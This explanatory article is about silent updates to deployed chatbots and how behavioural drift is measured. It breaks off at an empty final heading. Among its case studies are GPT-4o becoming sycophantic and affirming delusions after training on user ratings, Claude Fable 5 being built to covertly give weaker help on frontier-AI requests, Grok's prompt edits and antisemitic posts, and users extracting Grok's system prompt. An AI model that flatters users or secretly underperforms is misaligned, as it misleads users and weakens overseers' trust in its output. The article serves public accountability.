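# Public revision histories for deployed chatbots: recording how their answers and behavior change

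## What changes when a chatbot is updated?

A chatbot is a computer service that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them over the internet, so a company can change its chatbot for everyone overnight without changing its name. A public revision history would be a dated record of these changes, with the chatbot's answers before and after each one, somewhat as Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article. The information it would need to contain depends on which parts of a chatbot can change, and a chatbot has many parts.

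### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The model's behavior comes from billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The weights also hold what the model learned about the world in training, up to the date where the training material ends (the knowledge cutoff). A company changes the weights when it trains the model further, or when it saves money by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). Such changes typically affect all the weights at once (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Training aimed at one subject can therefore shift answers on another.

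The provider starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one in Claude's apps supplies the current date and encourages certain behaviors, and the company revises it periodically. These instructions can change the substance of an answer. In April 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who compares successive versions of the prompt, found a new rule that Claude should withhold specific diet and exercise numbers from users who show signs of disordered eating (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). The provider can add a rule like that by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

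Safety classifiers are separate programs that check a conversation for dangerous or forbidden content. They can block a reply or steer it. In Claude's apps, for example, a classifier that is triggered can add a reminder that the user didn't write, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026). The same page describes two products, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, that share one underlying model, with extra safety measures for biology and cybersecurity in Fable. A question about viruses could therefore get an answer from Mythos and a refusal from Fable.

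Many chatbots can also search the web and add the results to the model's input. The answer then depends on whether the model searches and on the pages it finds. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic used more than 200 questions, each in three variations, to test whether Claude would start a search. Search is one of many tools a chatbot can have, and adding or removing a tool changes what the chatbot can find out. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools in April 2026, it listed 23, including a weather service, a program for running code and a search through the user's past chats.

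Some chatbots use a router to decide which of several models handles a request. A thinking-time setting controls how much work the model does before it replies; OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-5.5 launched in April with this setting at "medium" by default. Memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones, so two people can ask the same thing on the same day and get different answers. The app determines what the user can switch on and how a photograph or a file reaches the model. Developers and researchers mostly bypass the app and query models through an API, a programming interface. Anthropic's revisions to its app's system prompt do not apply to the API, so anyone testing through the API is testing a somewhat different system from the one the public uses.

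*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups changes to a chatbot into three layers: the model (its weights), the system (prompts, classifiers, search, tools, routing and thinking time) and the surface (differences between the app and the API, or a switch of models during a conversation). Abraham and Bucknall argue that current AI rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

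### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Developers who build on a model need a way to keep using the same version. A snapshot is a version of a model, with its own identifier, that the provider says will not change. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at newer versions. For example, OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses.

The system around a model snapshot can change while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given identifier stay constant, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and sometimes cause minor differences in behavior. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said the weights had not changed.

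A silent update is a change to a deployed system that affects what users see and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date. This definition follows Abraham and Bucknall. An update is still silent if it is announced only as making the chatbot more helpful, without a named version and date. The term does not imply bad faith, since an engineer who fixes a fault without publishing a note has also made a silent update. Researchers call the measurable result behavioral drift, which is a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same kinds of input.

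### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Not every difference between two answers comes from an update. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top-scoring step, looking up the order, has a probability of 64%, and escalating the case has 20%. The 64% rises to 87% if the temperature is halved and falls to 45% if it is doubled. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Each token it picks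 becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

Even with the temperature at zero, when the program always takes the highest-scoring token, commercial servers often give different answers to identical requests. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracting the hundred billion billion gives 0, but subtracting the large number from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, affects the order of the sums. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab calls this variation the primary reason why identical requests get different results (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the lab's own test, summarized in the forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in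 LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Differences in chips and batch sizes can change a model's answers enough to look like an update. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of the same models on 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes, with random sampling switched off. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%, and almost all of that variation disappeared when the computer used more precise numbers. Most answers are less sensitive. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical noise has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. *How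 Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) finds that the problem at temperature zero arises in near-ties, where a difference in the last digit changes which token ranks first. When asked who leads a country, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one name will therefore keep giving that name, but a model whose training data ended around a change of government may well be split between two.

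### Facts, manner, refusals and ability

An update can alter a chatbot's answers in several ways, and a test for one kind of change can miss another. A factual change alters what the chatbot states as true in answer to the same question. A change of manner affects tone, length or layout. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". Anthropic left the instruction out for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumes this was because the newer model no longer overused those words. A change in ability affects how well the chatbot does a task. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 takes in images and told developers that some image tasks might improve.

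An update can change which questions a chatbot declines to answer. The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site on September 29, 2026. When asked that day about fraud in the 2020 election, it cited official findings that there had been none on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted President Trump's claims about inflation. It was unclear whether officials had altered the settings, and the White House said only that the site would continue to receive updates. A checker who counted only false statements would have missed the change, because the second reply contains none.

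Changes in written policy are a separate kind of change. In August 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention new wording on how assistants should handle false premises. This is a dated change in what the company intends, but it does not establish that ChatGPT began answering any question differently at that time.

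### A different name this week

Chatbots sometimes name a former office-holder as the current one. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants about the news. One of the broadcasters, Germany's DW, received an answer naming Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Three assistants named Francis as Pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, according to RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025).

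Suppose a user asks a chatbot in June 2025 who the chancellor of Germany is, and it answers Scholz. A week later the user asks again in the same words, and it answers Merz. The second answer is correct, but an improvement to the chatbot may not be the reason the answer changed.

When a chatbot begins to name the right leader after a change of government, the company may have moved the app to a newer snapshot trained on later material, or it may have kept the old weights and added a line to the system prompt. Anthropic has done both for the US presidency. Its prompt for Opus 4.6 includes a line saying that Donald Trump is president and took office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because its training data ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Opus 4.7 has a later cutoff and gives the correct answer from its weights.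 Anthropic dropped the line from that model's prompt, but it was still in the Opus 4.6 prompt in November 2026.

The web could also be the cause. Perhaps the chatbot searched only on the second occasion, or searched both times and found a page that its owner had corrected in between. In that case the chatbot company changed nothing. The router may also have sent the second request to a model with a later cutoff. Chauvin and colleagues note that some providers might switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy, which could as easily have produced the opposite error.

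The remaining explanation for a different answer is chance. If an unchanged model answers "Merz" nine times in ten and "Scholz" the other time, its answers to two separate requests will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

These cases look alike to the user. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven companies that offer both a chat app and an API, and none disclosed which dated snapshot was serving the app. None of the nine providers in their wider sample reported in its API responses which route a request had taken. Asking the chatbot for its version helps little, because it may get the name from its system prompt. The user could ask the same question 50 times and estimate fairly well how likely this week's system is to give each answer. But last week's system is no longer available to test, and one saved answer is very little evidence of how likely that system was to give it.

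Changes are easier to detect if someone was already asking the chatbot the same questions regularly before the update. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes chatbots presenting outdated information as current, along with a handful of clear inconsistencies. Daily records like these can show roughly when an answer changed and whether the change lasted, but not whether it came from an edit to the system prompt or from new model weights.

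### What a revision history would have to record

A useful entry for the chancellor's name would record what changed, whether the weights, a line of the prompt, a filter or the router, with the old and new versions side by side. It would also say when the change was made, whether all users got it at once, who decided on it and why. In a case like America.gov, the decision might be made by a government office rather than the company that built the model. Finally, the entry would show how the answers differ, using the same questions before and after the change, each asked enough times to rule out chance. Only those who run the system can supply the details of the change, its date, who decided on it and why. Outsiders can collect the answers if they started asking before the change.

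## How have unannounced changes come to light?

Companies have sometimes explained an unannounced change to a chatbot after users complained about it. Their accounts give dates and causes that outsiders could not have worked out. But companies have little reason to write about changes that nobody minded, so these accounts are a skewed sample and cannot be used to estimate how many changes never come to light.

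### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

Over April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a newly trained version under the same name. In its release notes for April 25, OpenAI said that GPT-4o was now better at choosing when to save memories and at solving science and math problems, and that "subtle changes" to its responses made it "more proactive".

Users also noticed that ChatGPT now praised almost any idea they put to it, which researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem too. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the new weights, the new weights with an edited prompt, and the old weights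 again. The release notes record the update and its withdrawal, but not the prompt edit.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more detailed explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

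In the second account, OpenAI also explains why it released the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and it relied on the favorable test results and user feedback. OpenAI had not drawn attention to the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It conceded that its release notes had contained too little information and promised to tell users about future updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones.

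### Grok's altered instructions

OpenAI had to retrain a model to produce that change, but the makers of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social platform X, have changed its political answers with a few lines of text. An early edit was a public correction. In 2024, after five secretaries of state complained that Grok was spreading wrong ballot deadlines, X made it point users to Vote.gov before answering election questions, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot*.

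In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's developer, xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval and that xAI had removed it. On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The next day xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

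In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. On July 12, xAI published a detailed explanation, which said that an update to the code around the model had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said the underlying model had not caused the problem.

Users noticed the May and July changes to Grok within hours, largely because its replies on X are public. Someone who gets a strange answer in a private chat cannot compare it with the answers other people received.

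### A thinking-time setting cut by mistake

On January 10, 2026, OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a ChatGPT model, spent on questions at its Standard and Light settings because OpenAI had observed that users preferred faster responses. For 25 days, the same update also accidentally reduced the time spent at the Extended setting, which users choose when they want more thorough work.

OpenAI published a release note on January 22 about a more conversational personality for another GPT-5.2 model, but did not mention thinking time. It made a further small cut to Standard on February 3, restored Extended on February 4, and described all of this in a note that day. It did not say who had found the mistake. This was nine months after the promise to be open about subtle updates.

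OpenAI has caught at least one bad update with its own monitoring. In June 2025 it withdrew a snapshot of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. The release notes have no entry for the deployment, so readers learned of the update from the note announcing its withdrawal.

### Faults in the running of Claude

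In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers were getting worse. The trouble at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The dated notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describe two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 starting on August 5, and its effect grew from August 29. The other affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 starting on August 26. Anthropic described both bugs on September 9, after fixing them, and published a technical account on September 17, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

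The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarizes the three faults covered in the technical account: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Because these faults were in the systems that run the models, a developer who had chosen a fixed snapshot of a model could still have received worse answers from it. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs, and said that it never deliberately lowers quality to cope with demand.

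The next round of complaints, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three separate changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released new code for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that it can see why it made each edit. The new code was supposed to clear out old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
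- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. It removed the line on April 20.

The full account came on April 23, 50 days after the first change. Each change had affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad and erratic decline. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests, and it had found no harm in several weeks of testing the length limit. One test showed a 3% drop only after engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. Anthropic had also introduced the limit on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a programmer who got worse code that week could reasonably have blamed the model.

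*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before it changed anything to editing almost at once. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of its data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced the reasoning itself. He did confirm the cut in default effort, but a cut made on March 4 can't explain how the decline started if it began in February. Laurenzo's logs were good evidence that something had changed, but much weaker evidence of what had changed.

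Anthropic announced the effort cut in the changelog and in a pop-up inside the program, though many users complained that the company had not highlighted it. Anthropic could not have announced the March 26 bug, because it didn't know about it. Researchers who monitored Claude through the API would have missed all three problems, since none of them affected the API. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit.

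Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a limit on its new model in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, the document on the model's tests and safety. Fable would deliberately give weaker help with requests related to cutting-edge AI development and not tell the user. Readers found the paragraph within hours of the model's release on June 9, 2026, and by the next day Anthropic had apologized and decided to make the limits visible. Testing probably would not have exposed the limits, because Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, and a deliberately weak answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. In the system card's dated list of corrections, Anthropic (2026) noted that certain concerns in the text applied to the earlier version of the safeguards.

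### Corrected election answers

The complaints about ChatGPT and Claude mostly concerned manner and quality. Corrections of fact have been even harder to trace. In 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven AI services common questions about the US midterm elections, worded exactly as in popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, reports the results of an October sample. Of the answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

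On November 2, the day before the election, the US broadcaster NPR brought the findings to a wider public in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Microsoft told NPR that it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions", according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The statement includes no date and identifies no corrected answer, so someone who had asked Copilot about a deadline in October could not tell from it whether to check again. By contrast, when NPR corrected the employer it had given for a man quoted in its story, it named both him and the right firm.

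Anthropic was more specific than Microsoft but addressed a different problem, telling NPR that it had recently updated the default instructions in Claude's web app to improve responses to requests for voting advice. NPR had found that Claude and three other chatbots first declined to recommend candidates, then listed some when pressed. The update might stop this without correcting factual errors, such as the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district, which were too late. Anthropic objected to the findings on factual errors because the researchers had done part of their work through the API, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

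Anthropic's published tests would not have caught a wrong deadline. One test used 600 prompts to check whether Claude helped with legitimate election requests and declined harmful ones. Two models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time, but a chatbot can pass that test and still give voters the wrong election date.

Anthropic publishes dated versions of its prompts, so its change to the instructions could in principle be found in them. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the version dated November 9, tells Claude to treat all candidates with the same effort and tone and not to volunteer arguments for or against them. It is unclear whether these are the changes Anthropic described to NPR a week earlier, and Willison points out that the company leaves important parts of the prompt unpublished. The same document contains a factual correction that anyone can check. It tells Claude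 to refer people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the helpline run by another organization, NEDA, no longer exists. A similar entry for the Michigan deadlines would have shown voters both the error and the right date.

Repeated testing can partly make up for a missing record. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked Copilot election questions before German state elections in 2024. Copilot blocked about 35% of them in August and about 80% in a later round, so the tests revealed a large change in Microsoft's safeguards without relying on a changelog. The American researchers planned to keep asking their questions through Election Day, so their full data could show whether Copilot's error rate fell.

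### Did ChatGPT start swearing?

On August 20, 2026, Graham Barlow described what he saw as a big change in ChatGPT's personality in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*. ChatGPT had used the f-word about a character in a television series, though he had written nothing stronger than "God damn". Some of his colleagues had noticed the same habit, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it. The swearing seemed to have started in the previous few days.

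OpenAI's release notes up to August 18 have no entry on swearing, but they list several changes that could have made ChatGPT sound different. In May, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5 Instant model "more natural in everyday conversations". On July 9 it began giving paying users a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and anyone who moved to it in August would have seen a new conversational style. The Model Spec revision came on August 18, but its summary in the release notes doesn't mention swearing. OpenAI could also have changed the prompt or the weights without announcing it.

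ChatGPT may also not have changed at all. "God damn" may have been enough to set the tone, and coincidences are easy to find among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If one in a million of them met an unprompted swear word in a given week, that would be 500 people, enough to start two Reddit threads. Once somebody asks whether others have noticed, people start to look for examples and remember them. To tell whether ChatGPT had changed, someone would have needed to know how often it swore in similar conversations in July. With Claude, an outsider could at least check one possible cause, because the published prompt has a rule against swearing unless the user asks for it or swears a lot.

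### Who noticed, and what had changed

In the table below, the times run from the start of the change to the provider's public explanation.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed | Time to explanation | Public record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Model weights | Users; some testers had doubts before release | 5 days; fuller account after 8 | Release note about memory, science and "subtle changes" |
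| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Users who got Grok to reveal it | Soon after users found the line | No published prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users of X | 1 day | No published prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions restored by a code update | Users of X | 5 days for the detailed account | xAI had promised in May to publish prompts |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Servers and software that run the models | Users | 35 days; technical account after 43 | No notice of these bugs before September 9 |
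| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | Thinking-time settings | OpenAI did not say | 25 days | No release note until February 4 |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Effort setting, session software, system prompt | Users | Effort cut: at once, in a pop-up; full account after 50 days | Changelog entry for the effort cut |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits present from release | Readers of the system card | Disclosed at release | One paragraph in 319 pages |
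| Election answers, fall 2026 | Claude: default instructions; Copilot: undisclosed | Researchers and a journalist | No dated explanation from Microsoft | Statements to NPR; Claude's published prompts |
| ChatGPT's swearing, August 2026 | Unknown, possibly nothing | Users and a journalist | Unresolved | No release note up to August 18 |

Unannounced changes usually came to light because outsiders reported them. The withdrawn o4-mini snapshot is the only case here in which a company credited its own monitoring. One reason is that users try things the company didn't think to test. Users were much better at noticing a change than at explaining it, and they noticed some kinds more easily than others. Offensive posts on X drew attention within hours, but a modest loss of quality took weeks to distinguish from ordinary bad luck. A wrong registration deadline looks just like a right one, and the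 researchers found such errors only by checking the answers.

Of the cases with a known cause, only the flattering GPT-4o and the withdrawn o4-mini snapshot involved a new version of the model. In the others, the company had changed the instructions, a setting, a safeguard or the software around the model. A history listing only model versions would therefore have missed most of these incidents, which fits Abraham and Bucknall's point that many changes happen in the system layer. To catch them, it would also have to cover routine engineering. Anthropic did not know about the Claude Code bug in March, but it could have recorded its March 26 change to how Claude Code handles old reasoning. Users who found Claude Code forgetful that week would then have had a date and a likely cause to report.

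## How much do deployed models change, and how good is the evidence?

Complaints can show that a chatbot seems different, but not how much it has changed. To measure that, researchers ask a model the same questions on two or more dates and compare the answers. Because a model's answers vary by chance, researchers also need a null test, which compares an unchanged model with itself to measure how much of the apparent change is noise. Even a real difference may come from how a company runs the model rather than from new weights.

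### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison dates from the year GPT-4 came out. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, used OpenAI's API to give eight tasks to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. On some of them, GPT-4 changed a great deal:

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
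| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answers multi-step questions correctly with a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Gives an answer to opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Gives a direct answer to sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Writes programs that run as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, for example.

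Several of the largest changes were in format. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, and the website that tested them rejected the marks. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March programs. Format problems also caused at least part of the very low March score with the search tool. GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but didn't write it in the form the surrounding software required, so the software returned an error.

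The prime-number result drew the most attention because many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a change in a model's behavior doesn't mean it has lost an ability. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat. Companies do regularly fine-tune the model afterward, a cheaper kind of training that affects which abilities it displays in response to a given prompt.

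Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. In their view, neither version was checking for divisors, and the model's usual guess had changed from prime to composite.

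Chen and colleagues' current text includes 500 composite numbers, and the March version is still more accurate, at 84% to 51%. The two results are probably compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 19 in 20 of those have a factor below 30, and many are even. The March version could identify these easy cases when it worked step by step, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction to work step by step and usually just answered no. It may still have had the ability, but the usual prompt no longer brought it out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is little comfort to a user whose methods have stopped working.

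Chen and colleagues ran something close to a null test on one task, a set of 1,506 opinion questions, by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of that change. They give no such figures for GPT-4, but chance is very unlikely to explain why its average answer on the prime-number task fell from 638 characters to 4.

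Overall scores can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point, but 27.9% of its answers changed. A revision history that recorded only the scores would show GPT-3.5 as almost unchanged.

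OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the differences most likely lie in the models themselves. They aren't evidence of a silent update, but they show how much an ordinary update can change, and that a developer who switched snapshots could not assume the new one would behave like the old.

*ChatLog* (2023) reports monthly tests of ChatGPT from that year, which give a rough idea of when it changed. Its score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Overall, results shifted mainly between March and April and between June and July, and were stable in April and May. This pattern suggests occasional updates more than constant drift. Scores can also rise and then fall back. On a test of recognizing emotions, ChatGPT scored 24.90% in June, 28.88% in July and 25.10% in September, so testing it only in June and September would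 have shown almost no change.

### Political and moral answers

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tracked 12 models in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions, asked each in 22 versions, and sent most of them to the models nearly every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They set the temperature to zero for most of the models to reduce chance variation. Some questions, such as how the election process works, should have had stable answers, while the answers to others could change with the news.

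The researchers converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how far each day's answer $u$ lay from the average $v$ of that model's answers to the same question:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A sudden, lasting change in this distance suggests an update. Cen and colleagues found three such jumps, on September 3, September 24 and October 2. They could explain only the October 2 jump, which affected only GPT-4o. OpenAI had moved the name "GPT-4o" from its May snapshot to its August one. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real model change.

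The September 3 jump is more doubtful. It appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and two rival companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day. The team was also testing dated snapshots of two of the Claude models, which should not have changed. According to a footnote, the researchers switched to a different version of Perplexity's model on September 3, so they were editing their own setup around that time. An accidental change to the code or instructions that all the models shared would explain the jump at least as well as two simultaneous updates. It would not explain why Google's Gemini showed no jump, although Gemini's answers varied so much from day to day that a small one could have been hard to see. Cen and colleagues did trace a fourth jump to their own setup. In mid-October, more answers from a version of GPT-4o with web search were reaching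 the length limit the researchers had set.

Because the study tested daily, each day's answers can be compared with the previous day's as a null test. Answers differed slightly and irregularly from day to day even at temperature zero, and the researchers could not explain why. The way batch size affects a server's sums would produce differences of this kind.

The study provides less evidence on whether the models' factual claims changed, because the distance measures similarity of meaning, not truth. Before September 3, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote and said that Kamala Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Afterward, it typically began with an apology and said it was not confirmed that Harris and Trump would be the nominees. The wording changed enough to register as a jump, but both answers were out of date because Harris had been nominated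 in early August.

On moral questions, the evidence mostly compares one model with another. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a psychological questionnaire about moral values to models from most of the major companies. The models relied on different values from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences were larger for more capable models. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore change the moral advice its users get, but the study did not follow any model over time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. But those editions were announced products, so comparing them doesn't show whether a model's values changed while its name stayed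 the same.

Kaplan reviewed several studies of drift, including those by Chen and colleagues and Naser, and found that none stated how small a change it could detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a finding of "no change" means that the model was stable or that the test was too crude to detect a change.

### The same model in the app and through the API

Cen and colleagues tested only through APIs because the chat apps limited how many questions a user could ask and adapted their answers to earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the ChatGPT app by hand to see how it responds to people sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT and the replies back again, for 20 turns per conversation. The researchers ran 14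 conversations each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app, and the same number through the API, for a total of 56.

Two assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviors, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They scored each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several. The average scores per reply were as follows:

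| Model and route | Harmful behavior | Helpful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 | 3.22 |

OpenAI presents the API names used in these tests as pointing to the models in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. The gap for GPT-5 was smaller and could be due to chance, given how much the results varied across only 14 conversations. The two graders agreed only moderately, but the main results hold with either grader's scores.

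The difference for GPT-4o may have come from the router. OpenAI said in a release note of October 3, 2025, that GPT-5 Instant would now handle the sensitive parts of conversations with models that don't reason before answering. These included GPT-4o, so some of the app's "GPT-4o" replies may have come from GPT-5. The results fit this explanation. In the app, GPT-4o's helpful behavior outweighed the harmful in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, where a router that checks for distress would be most likely to switch models, but in none of the five about conspiracies. Kirgis and colleagues note that nothing suggests the router was active in the API. If the router explains the gap, the app and the API could have been using the same GPT-4o weights while their users got very different answers.

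### GPT-5's reversal in fall 2025

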